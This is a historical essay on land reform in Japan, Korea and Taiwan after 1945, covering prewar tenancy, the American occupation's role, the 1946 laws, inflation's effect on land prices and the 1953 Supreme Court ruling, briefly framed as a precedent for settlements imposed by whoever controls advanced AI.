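# Land reform under occupation and external threat in postwar East Asia, and its value as a precedent for settlements imposed with advanced AI

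## Landlords and tenants in Japan, Korea and Taiwan before 1945

Between 1945 and 1953, landlords in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan lost most of the farmland they rented out, and their tenants became its owners. Land reform here means this compulsory transfer of farmland from landlords to the people who farm it. An American occupation army ordered the transfer in Japan. In southern Korea, an American military government began it and the new Korean republic finished it. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang (KMT), the Chinese Nationalist party that had just lost the mainland to the Communists, took the land from a local elite with which it had few ties. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) puts the share of farmland owned by its cultivators at 51 percent before the reform and 89 percent after it in Japan, and at 59 and 90 percent in Taiwan.

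A government or company that controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do, might be able to impose a settlement on people who had no way to refuse it. A settlement here is a lasting arrangement of who owns what and who decides. Postwar East Asia is a partial precedent, because entrenched landlords lost their property within a few years by the decision of a power they could not vote out or buy off. South Korea fits least well, since an elected assembly passed the main law there. The value of the precedent depends partly on how strong the landlords were in 1945 and how much of the reform others had already carried out by then.

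### How a tenancy worked

A tenant pays rent to farm someone else's land, while an owner-cultivator farms his or her own. In the rice villages of prewar Japan, the rent was normally a fixed quantity of rice for each plot, due after the harvest. In *Tenant Systems in Japan and Corea*, the Kyoto economist Kawada (1926) gives official averages for 1908 to 1912. On land of medium quality, rent was 53.5 percent of the crop where a field bore one crop a year and 56.9 percent where it bore two, though the tenant usually kept the whole second crop. The tenant had to buy seed, fertiliser and tools out of what remained.

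Few landlords and tenants in Japan put their leases in writing. Most leases had no end date, and those that ran for three to five years usually let the landlord take the land back whenever he saw a need. In practice, many families farmed the same fields for a lifetime and passed them to their sons. Grad (1948), in *Land Reform in Japan*, writes that a landlord could evict a tenant at will, but also that custom did not permit him to do so or to raise the rent above the normal level. Both can be true because the law gave tenants almost no protection, while the village usually gave them some in return for a deference that Grad compares to serfdom.

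Tenants seldom dealt with a single landlord. Kawano notes in *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan* that each contract covered one small parcel, typically about 0.05 chō. (A chō is close to one hectare, as are the Korean chungbo and the Taiwanese chia.) Farmers short of land bid against each other for these parcels, which pushed rents up until farming them left no profit. A tenant with several landlords could not play them off against each other, because he needed every plot and, by Grad's account, an insult to one landlord offended them all. A departing tenant could not claim payment for improvements he had made, so tenants spent their money on fertiliser, which pays back within the season, and left trees to the owners. In 1929 tenants worked 55 percent of Japan's paddy land but only about a quarter of its orchards and tea gardens.

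The fixed rent was in practice a maximum, since the landlord did not ask for more after a good season. After a poor one, landlord and tenant inspected the field together, estimated the standing rice by eye or cut and measured a sample, and then negotiated a reduction. This protected the tenant against bad weather but little else. Kurosaki's *Poverty and Agrarian Relations in Pre-War Japan* takes an example from *The Soil*, a 1910 novel by a landlord's son who modelled its characters on real people in his hamlet. Kanji, a tenant with less than half a hectare of paddy, cannot pay his full rent one year because he had to pay for his wife's funeral. A death in the family does not qualify for a reduction, so the landlord's wife lets him pay less and records the shortfall as a loan.

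The landlord was thus often the lender too. Grad estimates that landlords and wealthy owners borrowed at 5 or 6 percent, while tenants paid 10, 15 and sometimes 25 percent. *The Fable of Land Reform*, a dissenting study, treats the lease itself as a form of credit. It let local people with money fund farmers whom no bank knew, and the power to evict was the only security they needed. This is a fairly accurate description of Kanji's position, though whether tenancy was inefficient is a separate dispute.

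Landlords also held political power, serving as mayors and in the prefectural assemblies. Around 1900, about a third of the members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, directly represented the landed class, according to Huizer (1971).

Tenants in Korea had worse terms than those in Japan. Landlord and tenant usually split the paddy crop in half, often using an estimate made before the harvest, and Kawada reports that a high estimate could raise the landlord's share to 70 percent. Landowners were supposed to pay the land tax, but 48 percent of tenants paid it in 1930, according to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*. Taiwanese tenants, like Japanese ones, owed a fixed amount of grain under leases that were rarely written down. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, put colonial rents there at around half the crop on paddy land and 35 percent on dry land. By 1948, after the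 disruption of the war, the average rent had reached 56.8 percent of the crop, and 70 percent in some counties.

### One household's year

*Agricultural Depression and Japanese Villages* summarises a survey of farm budgets from 1912, in which the average tenant household had six members and worked 1.4 chō.

The family's income for the year was 705 yen. Its rice crop was worth 450 yen, other grain brought in 123, cocoons and similar products 57, and wages and sundry earnings 75. By custom the rent was due by the end of December, and the tenant generally carried the rice to the landlord's barn himself. The rent came to 253 yen, or 56 percent of the value of the rice. The remaining rice was worth 197 yen, less than the 256 yen the family spent on food and drink. After rent, 56 yen for fertiliser and a few small costs, the family had 389 yen to live on. It spent 358 of them, including 24 on clothing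 and 8 on taxes.

The tenant family's surplus was 31 yen. A rice harvest 7 percent below normal would have wiped it out unless the landlord agreed to reduce the rent, which partly explains why people fought so hard over rent reductions. This was a comparatively comfortable tenant family. Kurosaki cites figures showing that 72 percent of all farm households worked less than one chō that year. Owner-farmers in the survey, with two chō and seven people to feed, paid 90 yen in taxes and still had 109 yen left.

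Rising prices still left tenants with little surplus. By 1920 the average tenant's rice was worth 1,041 yen, more than double the earlier figure. But rent was paid in rice, so its value rose with the price of rice and reached 522 yen. Fertiliser costs had also nearly tripled, and the household's surplus that year was 5 yen.

### Who owned the land

Writers commonly measure tenancy as either the share of farmland that is rented or the share of households that rent, and they often confuse the two. The household figure is usually higher because it includes families that own most of their fields and rent only one. *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Kim and Lee, 2025) cites earlier work by Shin for a Korean figure of over 70 percent, but describes it once as a share of land and once as a share of households. The paper's own county records show that 61 percent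 of land was rented.

| | Farmland under tenancy | Households renting all or nearly all their land | Households renting at least some land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46% in November 1945 (Kawano) | 29% in April 1946 (Grad) | 67% in April 1946 (Grad) |
| Korea | 61%, average of 154 southern counties, late 1930s (Kim and Lee) | 54%, whole of Korea, 1942 (Shin) | 78%, whole of Korea, 1942 (Shin) |
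| Taiwan | about 41% before the reform (Chiang and colleagues) | 36% "tenant households", 1950 (Kim and Wang) | no matching figure; 68% did not fully own their land in the median township, 1950 (Kim and Wang) |

Chiang and colleagues report that 51 percent of land in Japan was owner-cultivated, which implies a tenancy share of 49 percent, slightly above Kawano's figure. Korea had by far the most tenancy by either measure.

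Land ownership in Japan was unequal, but few holdings were large. The top 3 percent of landholders had 29 percent of the land, while the bottom 75 percent had less than 34 percent. By Grad's figures, only 45,784 people owned ten chō (about 25 acres) or more in 1940, when the average American farm was more than six times that size. A few owners had as much as 1,500 chō. More than two million people owned less than half a chō, and hundreds of thousands of them rented land out, such as a farmer who took a job in the city and let his fifth of a chō to a neighbour. In Taiwan, too, even the largest farms were modest by world standards, and over 60 percent of owner-cultivators had less than one chia.

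Most of the landlords who lost their land were rich only by comparison with their tenants. Their power as a class came from holding village offices and seats in parliament while also controlling credit. Their modest wealth probably made them easier to overpower than great estate owners, who would have had private wealth to spend on resistance. It also meant that any serious reform would have to take land from a very large number of seemingly ordinary people.

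Land ownership was more unequal in Korea, where landlords made up 3.6 percent of farm households in 1930 but owned two-thirds of the paddy land. Shin describes most of them as absentee landlords, who lived outside the villages where they rented out land.

### What Japanese rule left in Korea and Taiwan

Japan took Taiwan in 1895, made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. In both places the colonial authorities wanted to know who owned each field so that they could tax it and buyers could purchase it safely. They surveyed Taiwan's land between 1898 and 1905.

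Before Japanese rule, the Korean monarchy had begun its own land survey. Between 1898 and 1904 its officials measured the fields of 203 counties, about two-thirds of the country, and raised the taxable total there by 23 percent. Lee (2014) explains in *Land Reform and Colonial Land Legislation in Korea, 1894–1910* that they cared more about who would pay the tax than about who owned the land, and many entries carried false names. They also failed to resolve overlapping claims. On some reclaimed land, a palace or public office held the right to cultivate, an intermediary had paid for the clearing, and the farmers who had supplied the labour also had a claim. The Japanese administration recognised a single owner for each plot, brought in Japan's registration system, and cancelled the other claims without compensation. The Americans who arrived in 1945 were therefore not the first outside power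 to rewrite Korean land rights by decree, and Japan had done so at the expense of small claimants.

The registers mattered later because a government cannot enforce a cap on landholdings without knowing who holds what. It is harder to judge how much they mattered, since the KMT still ordered a new survey in 1952 to identify the owners of the plots it meant to take.

Colonial rule also left large Japanese-owned estates. In Korea, Japanese and Korean landlords bought land from indebted smallholders. Owner-farmers fell from 22.8 percent of farm households in 1913 to 16.3 percent in 1932, while pure tenants rose from 41.7 percent to 52.8 percent. By the end of the war, Japanese owners, including the semi-official Oriental Development Company, held 282,480 chungbo in the south. This was 13 percent of southern farmland and nearly 17 percent of the paddy, much of it on the fertile plains. In Taiwan,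 about a fifth of all arable land became public land, and four Japanese sugar corporations had held the largest blocks of it.

After Japan's surrender, the owners of these estates could not resist, so the new authorities in Seoul and Taipei could take the land over and later sell it to tenants without confronting local landlords. Japan had no such estates, and all the land for its reform had to come from Japanese owners.

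### Tenancy policy before the Americans arrived

*Tradition and Law in Conflict* counts about 70,000 disputes between Japanese tenants and landowners from 1920 to 1941. Yagi (1936), in *The Current Land Problem and the Establishment of Peasant Proprietorship*, observes that most disputes had once been about temporary rent cuts, but by the mid-1930s, when there were more than 5,000 a year, a large proportion began with a landlord demanding his land back. In Korea, Shin counts 15 disputes in 1920 and 31,799 in 1937, an increase so steep that the later figure probably includes much smaller disputes. The colonial government in Korea generally sided with landlords, although it issued an ordinance on tenancy terms in 1934.

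The Japanese government first tried lending tenants money to buy the land they farmed. The loans began in 1920, but the funds were small, the interest was high and the paperwork was tedious, and Yagi judges that the early loans achieved practically nothing. In 1922 the government added a second source of money, the reserves of the state life insurance scheme. Some critics thought the whole policy was a favour to landlords who wanted to sell. Yagi thought nationalising the land would cost the state too much. A law to secure tenants' rights would be cheap, and Yagi considered it an essential first step, but it would not make tenants owners. Yagi thought ownership was the best answer, but with 46.7 percent of farmland under tenancy in 1934, it would be very expensive. Every version of the plan stayed small because it assumed that the state would pay landlords roughly the market price.

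War weakened landlords' hold over tenants in Japan. The government needed food, and landlords who did not farm contributed little to producing it. The Agricultural Land Adjustment Act of 1938 set up local land commissions to mediate disputes, which Godo identifies as the predecessors of the postwar commissions. The study *日本戦時農地政策の研究* (on Japan's wartime farmland policy) records a rent control order in 1939 and controls on the use of farmland in 1941.

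*The historical basis of the agricultural land reform in Japan* (Noda 2005) makes the strongest case that the reform had Japanese roots. Noda finds that the third round of the programme to create owner-farmers, which began in 1943, was about as large as the first reform law the Japanese government drafted after the war. By 1945 the government, the Diet and the national agricultural association had all agreed to end the rights of landowners, especially those of absentee and large landowners. This helps explain how a ministry could produce a land bill within weeks of the surrender, before the occupation authorities had ordered one.

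Japan would not necessarily have carried out the same reform unaided. Noda concedes that one question was still open at the surrender: what to do about landlords who lived in their own villages. In late 1945 a Japanese cabinet first proposed letting each of them keep five chō, and by Grad's figures only about 152,000 people in the country owned more than that.

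## Japan: how the occupation transferred the land, 1945 to 1950

The cabinet that chose five chō overruled its own Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry, whose officials had wanted three. Hiroo Wada directed the ministry's drafting in the autumn of 1945. At a meeting in October, General Douglas MacArthur, the American Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, had told the prime minister, Baron Shidehara, that a democratic Japan needed agrarian reform. (SCAP refers to both MacArthur and his headquarters in Tokyo.) The ministry wrote its own bill, but it knew roughly what the occupiers wanted.

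### The Japanese bill and MacArthur's order

Japan had about 2.6 million chō of rented land. By Grad's account, officials expected a three-chō limit to transfer 1.5 million chō to tenants and a five-chō limit only 0.95 million. Even the lower figure was optimistic, because the limit applied to each person, so a landlord could divide an estate among relatives. An owner who lived in the next village also did not count as absentee, and landlords and tenants would negotiate many of the sales directly.

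The Progressive and Liberal parties, which dominated the Diet, still thought the bill too radical. They wanted to let landlords keep more than five chō in "exceptional cases" and go on collecting rent in rice if the tenant agreed, though most tenants would have had little choice. The agriculture minister, Matsumura, defended the five-chō limit by saying that government policy was to send absentee owners back to farm their own fields, although the reform was meant to help the tenants already farming them.

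On 9 December 1945, while the Diet was debating, MacArthur ordered the Japanese government to "destroy the economic bondage which has enslaved the Japanese farmer" and to submit a programme by 15 March 1946 (SCAP 1945). The programme had to transfer land from absentee owners to the people working it, and let tenants buy other rented land at fair prices in instalments they could afford. It also had to provide cheap credit, stable crop prices and independent cooperatives to keep the new owners from falling back into tenancy. The order set no retention limit (the largest area an owner may keep) and no target for how much land should change hands. Three of the five rural ills it listed (overcrowding, unfair taxes and arbitrary crop quotas) had little to do with landlords.

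The Diet passed the cabinet's bill at the end of December anyway, apparently hoping to satisfy MacArthur. It did not satisfy him, and the law was never enforced.

### Who wrote the order

MacArthur pursued land reform although Washington never ordered it. Robert Fearey, a young State Department official at the time, later explained how the idea reached MacArthur. His account, given at a 1978 symposium, appears in the MacArthur Memorial's *The Occupation of Japan* (1980). During the war, Fearey noticed that nobody planning the occupation was working on farm tenancy. He sought out Wolf Ladejinsky, an émigré from Ukraine who studied Japanese land tenure for the US Department of Agriculture, and wrote a study with his advice. Older Japan specialists objected that a reform might disrupt the food supply.

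In Tokyo, Fearey gave the study to George Atcheson, MacArthur's political adviser, who passed it on. Several days later two colonels burst into Fearey's office. They said MacArthur had taken the study home overnight and wanted a directive along the same lines. Officers at headquarters then wrote the directive.

The Foreign Service Journal (2026) calls Ladejinsky the main architect of the reform. He had written the agricultural section of the American military's 1944 handbook on Japan, but he reached Tokyo only in December 1945, the month of the order. He therefore influenced the order mostly through Fearey's study and his earlier writing. He contributed more directly to the law that followed, although it went further than his plan on the most important number.

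### The Allied Council and the laws of October 1946

The government's new plan of March 1946 still let a resident landlord rent out five chō. SCAP found the plan unsatisfactory and in May sent the ministry an unpublished memorandum listing the changes it wanted. SCAP also asked for advice from the Allied Council for Japan, a body in Tokyo with one member each for the United States, the Soviet Union, China and the British Commonwealth.

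The Commonwealth member, an Australian named William Macmahon Ball, had two working days to study the plan before the council met on 29 May. He reported in the cable *Ball to Department of External Affairs* (Ball, 1946) that he had proposed cutting the limit to three chō "or possibly less" and had warned that tenants who had to bargain directly with landlords would probably get bad agreements.

*Encouraging 'Democracy' in a Cold War Climate* (2001), a study of Australian policy, describes how his economic adviser, Eric Ward, then tried to work out what limit a serious reform would need. Ladejinsky and his colleague William Gilmartin had already drafted a plan, but SCAP had set it aside. They suspected that this was the work of officers in the agricultural section who cared more about food production during Japan's food crisis. They gave Ward a copy. SCAP's reformers had settled on a limit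 of three chō, which Ward calculated would release 45 percent of rented land, against 35 percent for five chō. Ward thought success required 70 percent, which meant a limit of one chō. Ball reported in a cable to his minister, *Ball to Evatt*, that SCAP's farm experts substantially agreed.

The Soviet member, General Derevyanko, wanted to confiscate land above a certain area. According to *Japanese Land* (1946) in the New Zealand newspaper Press, the council rejected his plan and he then supported Ball's. Atcheson, who chaired the council for the United States, reserved his approval. A week later, MacArthur told Ball that the proposals were "most constructive and valuable".

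Historians and participants disagree about who deserves the credit. Grad says SCAP's unpublished May memorandum already contained nearly all of Ball's points, and that the Japanese public credited Ball only because it had heard about the council's debate. Takekazu Ogura, a ministry official who worked on the bill, wrote in 1979 that its drafters relied mainly on the Commonwealth proposal because MacArthur's order had lacked clear ideas. Both may be right about most of the provisions, since Ward had the American plan in front of him when he wrote his own, but the one-chō limit probably came from Ward.

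SCAP issued no second directive. In a later cable to the same department, Ball (1946) reported that SCAP had told the government to prepare a new bill and had given detailed help in drafting it. A Tokyo newspaper meanwhile wrote that the government had prepared the bill "on its own initiative". On 21 October 1946 it became two laws, whose numbers SCAP (1948) gives in a later order. Law No. 43 governed the purchase and resale of land. Law No. 42 revised the Agricultural Land Adjustment Act of 1938, which covered tenancy and the land committees. The main changes since December 1945, as Grad describes them, were these:

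| | Law of December 1945 | Laws of October 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented land a resident landlord could keep | 5 chō per person | 1 chō on average, 4 in Hokkaido |
| Absentee landlord | Owner living beyond the neighbouring villages | Owner living outside the village where the land lay |
| Method of sale | Direct negotiation, or purchase through agricultural associations | Compulsory sale to the state, which resold to tenants |
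| Elected seats on village committees | 5 tenants, 5 owner-cultivators, 5 landlords | 5 tenants, 2 owner-cultivators, 3 landlords |
| Time allowed | 5 years | Until 31 December 1948 |
| Expected transfer | At most 0.95 million chō | Slightly over 2 million chō |

The occupation imposed the scale and speed of the reform. Grad attributes practically all of these changes to pressure from SCAP's experts in "endless conferences", and says that Diet members understood they had to approve the result. American pressure doubled the amount of land to be transferred on paper, and probably more than doubled it in practice, because the first law had loopholes.

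The reform did not originate entirely with the occupation. Japanese officials drafted both bills, and the wartime government had already weakened the landlords' position by making tenants deliver their rent rice to the state, which paid landlords a lower price than it paid farmers. By the end of 1945 it paid farmers 300 yen for a koku of rice (about 150 kilograms) and landlords 55. The occupation took up a plan that part of the Japanese state already wanted, made it much stronger, and overrode the parliament that would have blocked it. An outside power that found no such officials would have a harder task.

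### Demilitarisation or anti-communism

The Foreign Service Journal quotes MacArthur's later verdict that the reform "did more to cut the ground from under the Japanese communists" than any other measure of the occupation. But in its December 1945 order, SCAP gave democracy and human dignity as the reasons and did not use the word communism. According to Partner's *Rural Life Under the Occupation*, the prevailing view among American advisers at the time was that "feudal" conditions in the countryside had helped cause Japanese aggression. On this theory, desperate tenants had supported the militarists, and giving tenants land would make another war less likely.

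The December order is weak evidence that nobody was thinking about communism. The United States was still formally working with the Soviet Union, and an official order to the Japanese government was an unlikely place to announce an anti-communist aim. Fearey's 1958 letter to the sociologist Ronald Dore suggests that the worry existed before the surrender. He recalled that in the Washington debate, sceptics had feared that a disruptive reform would open the way to communism, while supporters had believed that leaving the tenants as they were would be the greater danger in the long run. But he was writing thirteen years later, during the Cold War, which may have affected which arguments he remembered best.

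In February 1948, SCAP was still justifying the reform as essential to a "truly free and democratic" society. By 1951 the emphasis had shifted. Williamson (1951), who had been deputy chief of SCAP's Agriculture Division, wrote that farmers had supported the army before the war and that tenants had remained receptive to "any extremist ideology" after it. Preventing another war was probably the main reason for the decision in 1945, and communism was a secondary concern. Anti-communism became the standard explanation only later, once it was the main aim of American policy in Asia.

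The Japanese government had a more immediate reason to cooperate, because the country was short of food. Japan's Ministry of Finance, in *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*, presents the reform as an attempt to grow more food by giving farmers their own land. The same shortage had made some American officials wary of the reform.

### What an owner could keep

A landlord had to sell all the land he owned as an absentee, meaning outside the town or village where he lived. Grad gives the case of a Mr Ambe, who lived in the town of Fukaya and owned 40 chō in and around it. He could keep one chō within the town limits but lost all his land in the surrounding villages, even in one that was closer to his mansion than some of his fields in the town were. The rule also applied to poor people, including farmers who had taken a job in the city and let a tiny plot to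 a neighbour, but a farmer who fell ill and stayed in the village could rent out half a chō and keep it.

A resident landlord could keep about one chō of rented land. This was an average, and the actual limit ran from 0.6 chō in Hiroshima and five other prefectures to 1.5 in Aomori and Miyagi. On the northern island of Hokkaido, where farms were much larger, it was four chō. (One later account gives three for Hokkaido, but Grad and Williamson, who both wrote while the reform was under way, agree on four.)

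Owner-cultivators could keep about three chō, or 12 in Hokkaido. They could keep more if the family farmed it without hired labour, or if dividing the farm would make it less productive. Fewer than 18,000 farms outside Hokkaido were that large, and most of them probably qualified for an exception. So the reform changed who owned Japan's small farms but hardly changed their size. It also excluded forests, so landlords in mountain districts kept much of their power over their neighbours.

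For land that stayed rented, the law capped rent at 25 percent of the crop on paddy and 15 percent on dry fields. It also required rent to be paid in money and leases to be in writing. The caps look like a large gain over prewar rents of around half the crop, but some tenants complained that they would be worse off than in 1945 and 1946, when the two-price system for rice had cut the landlord's share to about 18 percent of the crop's official value. Grad worried mainly about eviction. A landlord could end a lease if it seemed "reasonable" for him to farm the land himself, and because land was so scarce, he could use that threat to secretly collect more than the legal rent.

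### From landlord to tenant

The farmers of each village, town and city elected a land committee, more than 11,000 in all. Tenants, owner-cultivators and landlords each chose their own members, and three other seats went to "learned and experienced" people. The national rule gave tenants five of the ten elected seats, more than the landlords had, but tenants still needed two allies for a majority on the full committee of 13. The division of seats varied, and in Niigata prefecture landlords had only two of the ten elected seats.

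The committee first established who was farming each plot on 23 November 1945, the day newspapers reported the cabinet's plan. It then listed the land that owners had to sell and set a price for each parcel below a national ceiling. Either side could appeal to a prefectural committee of ten tenants, six landlords, four owner-cultivators and at least five appointees. A central committee in Tokyo decided general policy.

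The state then bought the land and resold it, giving first choice to the tenant who had been farming it on the November date. This prevented the kind of private bargaining that Ball had warned about, because landlord and tenant never had to agree on anything. Most families stayed in the same houses and kept working the same fields.

Registration was the largest part of the work. For each parcel, officials checked the boundaries and title with the tax office and the land registry, and the committee filed a transfer in the name of the prefectural governor. They did this when the state bought the land and again when it sold it. Williamson counts about 30 million parcels and 60 million registry entries, nearly all complete by March 1950.

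Grad and Williamson disagree about how well the committees worked. Williamson gives them most of the credit for the reform's success. Grad, writing while the reform was under way, thought that landlords should have had no seats at all. He also criticised the government for not paying members, despite SCAP's urging. As a result, he wrote, honest but poor farmers declined to serve and others took secret donations. Partner's local evidence suggests that much depended on how bold the tenant members were. In Niigata, known for its radical committees, tenants set land prices so low that the ministry and the local American commander pushed them to offer the landlords more.

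### The price of one paddy field

The price of a paddy field was capped at 40 times its official rental value in 1938. At the national average, this came to 757.60 yen for one tan, a tenth of a chō. A state subsidy of about 221 yen brought the landlord's total to 978.33 yen, though only part of a large landlord's land qualified for the subsidy. He received most of the money as government land bonds, which came in units of 1,000 yen, ran for 24 years and paid 3.66 percent interest. For ten such fields, he would have received seven bonds and 576 yen in cash, plus the subsidy.

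The tenant owed 757.60 yen. He could pay at once or over 24 years at 3.2 percent interest, which comes to about 46 yen a year. His payments and other costs of ownership could not in any year exceed a third of the land's gross income.

Inflation then made both sums almost worthless. Japan's Ministry of Finance reports a 55-fold rise in wholesale prices between 1944 and 1948, which began with large payments to returning soldiers and war contractors. The table converts each sum into rice at the official price paid to farmers:

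| Date | Price of 60 kg of rice | Rice equal to the tenant's 757.60 yen | Rice equal to the landlord's 978.33 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1945 | 60 yen | 758 kg | 978 kg |
| November 1946 | 220 yen | 207 kg | 267 kg |
| Early 1948 | 700 yen | 65 kg | 84 kg |
| November 1949 | 1,747 yen | 26 kg | 34 kg |

The 1945 price comes from Ouchi in *The Japanese Land Reform*, the 1948 price from Grad, and the other two from Williamson. An average tan yielded about 300 kilograms of rice a year. The field therefore cost the tenant about two and a half harvests when the government calculated the land prices, and less than a tenth of a harvest four years later. In 1937 it would have cost nearly nine harvests.

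These figures understate the tenant's gain because he could sell part of his crop on the black market. Grad estimates that in early 1948 a farmer who delivered the usual quota to the state and sold the rest in the village could make 11,350 yen from one tan in a year, or 15 times what the field had cost him. Most early buyers paid the whole price at once. Landlords in Niigata complained that a tan was worth "no more than a straw mat". The bonds that landlords held each paid 36.60 yen a year, enough by late 1949 to buy a little over a kilogram of rice.

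Nobody seems to have planned this. The government had frozen land prices in 1939, and in 1946 it had no other legal price to use. Grad says the Diet paid little attention to the question in December 1945 because its members expected the reform to fail. SCAP's experts saw what would happen but had little sympathy for the landlords. One alternative was to pay them in bonds worth a fixed amount of rice, but the reformers were trying to abolish payments in rice, which they considered medieval.

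Williamson says that the official price was close to the market price when the government set it. This is hard to believe, because one landowner was secretly selling fields at 8,000 yen a tan.

As prices rose, landlords asked for more money and the authorities refused. Williamson explains that any increase would have encouraged other owners to hold out and would have been unfair to those who had already sold. Higher payments would also have added to the inflation. These arguments are reasonable, but they mean that the authorities chose not to correct a confiscation that had begun by accident. Landlords challenged the price in court and lost.

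The frozen prices did help landlords in one respect, because the wealth tax the government imposed in 1947 also valued property at 1939 prices. Grad knew a landowner who paid the whole tax by selling three clocks on the black market.

### Evictions and evasion

Landlords had more than ten months to prepare between the first news of a reform and the final law. The ministry estimated that they demanded their land back from tenants in 250,000 cases between August 1945 and June 1946. Some took over the farming themselves to claim the three chō allowed to owner-cultivators. Others divided their land among their children or sold it through intermediaries. As Buddhist abbots drove tenants off temple fields, they sent monks and acolytes to work the land.

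The November 1945 date was supposed to undo all this. Suppose a landlord with ten chō evicted his tenants, sold four chō, gave three to his son and farmed the last three. A committee that followed the law would leave him one chō and return the other nine to the evicted tenants. But in the village of Nakaze, an absentee owner from Tokyo secretly sold much of his land and kept two chō, which he farmed with hired labour, and the committee did nothing. The tenants appealed to the American military officials in their prefecture.

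Courts were often more sympathetic to landlords than the land committees were. In Otawara, Tochigi prefecture, a court barred tenants from the land of 14 landlords without hearing any of the tenants, and the land committee could not afford to appeal. Partner also cites a complaint that more than 400 tenants around Utsunomiya had reported illegal repossessions and that prosecutors had investigated none of them. In Kyushu, landlords denounced committee members to the military authorities as "reds". The maximum fine for obstruction was 500 yen, which by 1948 was a few days' wages for a labourer.

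In the autumn of 1947, landlords also began to form their own unions. SCAP responded on 4 February 1948 by ordering the government to buy the remaining land without delay and to act against anyone who obstructed the reform through bribery or intimidation.

Grad thought the evictions did not reach "very significant proportions", mainly because every sale needed official permission and tenants who had heard about the reform resisted. But nobody appears to have counted how many of the 250,000 demands succeeded.

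### How much land changed hands

Resale was slow at first. By March 1948 the state had acquired 1.62 million chō, including 278,000 that owners had handed over to pay the wealth tax, but had resold only 281,000. Grad calculated that at that rate resale would finish nearly three years after the December 1948 deadline, and feared that the occupation would end first. He blamed landlord resistance and the government's decision to try to consolidate farmers' scattered plots at the same time. Resale then sped up sharply, and by July 1950 about 98 percent of the acquired land had gone to new owners.

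The Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, in *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, puts total purchases at 1.74 million hectares. Williamson reports that the state had acquired a total of 4.76 million acres (about 1.93 million hectares) of cultivated land by July 1950. The difference may be land that the state obtained in other ways, such as in payment of taxes. Administering the reform cost about 13.5 billion yen, slightly more than Grad's minimum estimate of the land's value at official prices.

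According to Williamson, the rented share of farmland fell from 46 percent to 11 percent. He seems to have calculated the second figure by subtracting the land sold from the land once rented. If so, it doesn't account for any fields that landlords took back. But Ouchi, using ministry statistics, also puts the share at around 10 percent in 1950. By his figures, full tenants fell from nearly a third of farmers before the war to 5 percent.

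The tenants who rented the most land gained the most. In Kosugi, the Niigata village that Partner studied, Haga Yūkichi had rented nearly all of his two hectares from as many as seven landlords. He received title to all of it and became one of the larger landowners in the hamlet. His neighbour Sakaue Kurakichi, who also depended on wages, was renting only 0.7 hectares by the end of the war. He could not buy 0.3 hectares of this because it belonged to the prefecture and the law did not cover it.

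## Japan: why the reform lasted after the Americans left

After the occupation ended on 28 April 1952, American generals could no longer overrule Japanese courts or the Diet, and either could have undone the reform. The courts could have ruled that the state had paid the landlords too little. The Diet could have repealed the limits on owning and renting land, allowing richer owners to slowly buy out poorer ones, as they had before the war.

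Neither happened, and tenancy went on shrinking. By Ouchi's figures, owner-cultivators rose from 62 percent of farmers in 1950 to more than 80 percent in 1965, and the tenancy share had fallen to 6 percent by 1955. About a third of the growth in owner-cultivated land came from landlords who took back fields to farm themselves, and the rest came from tenants who bought their fields.

The government had also settled its debt to the landlords early. Their land bonds were supposed to run for more than two decades, but according to the official explanation of a March 1951 law, the state bought some back in fiscal 1949 and set out to redeem the rest in fiscal 1950. This left a later government with almost nothing to renegotiate. It also made the landlords' losses permanent, because inflation had already made the bonds nearly worthless.

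### The landlords' case in the Supreme Court

Article 29 of the 1947 constitution lets the state take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". One landowner, whose dry fields the state had taken under a November 1947 order, argued that the price had to be just on the day the state took the land. The official price dated from the end of 1945, and most other prices had since risen many times over.

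On 23 December 1953 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected this argument by eleven votes to four. The majority defined just compensation as a reasonable sum calculated from the price one could expect in the economic conditions of the time, but not necessarily equal to it. Another clause of Article 29 lets the law define property rights to suit the public welfare. The majority reasoned that a law could therefore restrict the price of land as well as its use, and that there might then be no free market price to use as a standard.

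The judges went through the government's arithmetic for one tan of average paddy:

| Step | Yen |
|---|---|
| Value of an average crop at the official prices of late 1945, with by-products | 248.75 |
| Minus production costs | 212.37 |
| Minus a profit for the farmer, set at 4 percent of costs | 8.50 |
| Yearly return from owning the land | 27.88 |
| Sum that would earn 27.88 yen a year at the government bond rate of 3.68 percent | 757.60 |

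The result was almost exactly 40 times the official rental value of 19.01 yen, which explains the cap of 40. For dry fields, officials scaled the paddy price down by the ratio between the two kinds of land in a 1943 bank survey to get a cap of 48. They calculated the subsidy for landlords separately, starting from the rent a landlord could collect instead of the farmer's profit.

The majority's answer on inflation is less convincing than its arithmetic. It said that official rice prices had risen after 1945 mainly because farmers' costs had risen, so landlords, who produced nothing, had no claim to a matching increase. But if the crop's value and the costs had both risen tenfold, the yearly return in the table would also have risen tenfold, and so would the land price.

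The argument from earlier controls is stronger. Since 1938 the government had frozen rents, capped land prices, restricted sales and finally required rent in money. The majority held that by 1947 so little was left of a landlord's rights that his land could hardly have a market price. Justice Kuriyama, who agreed with the result, described what remained as the right to collect a controlled cash rent. That description is fair, but the state that paid for the land had also imposed the controls. Any government could likewise regulate away most of an asset's value and then pay for what was left.

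The majority also treated the reform as Japanese policy. It conceded that such a drastic change would not have come so quickly without Allied orders, but said the reform followed the direction of national policy since 1938. This gave the transfer a legal basis that did not depend on MacArthur's authority.

Justices Inoue and Iwamatsu disagreed on this point. They saw the reform as a revolutionary measure, carried out under an occupier's orders and outside the constitution, which the landlords had obeyed because they had no choice. They argued that once the peace treaty ended the occupier's authority, courts could no longer enforce an unconstitutional cap on the price. Justice Mano thought just compensation meant the full value of each particular plot, and that the whole nation should bear the cost. Justice Saitō pointed out that the government itself had since raised the multiplier for paddy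 from 40 to 280.

The four would have let owners sue for more money, but not for the return of their land. Mano noted that only cases already in the courts could benefit, since the law allowed only one month to bring a suit. Even if the landlords had won, the tenants would have kept their fields, and the government would have owed more money to only a limited number of litigants.

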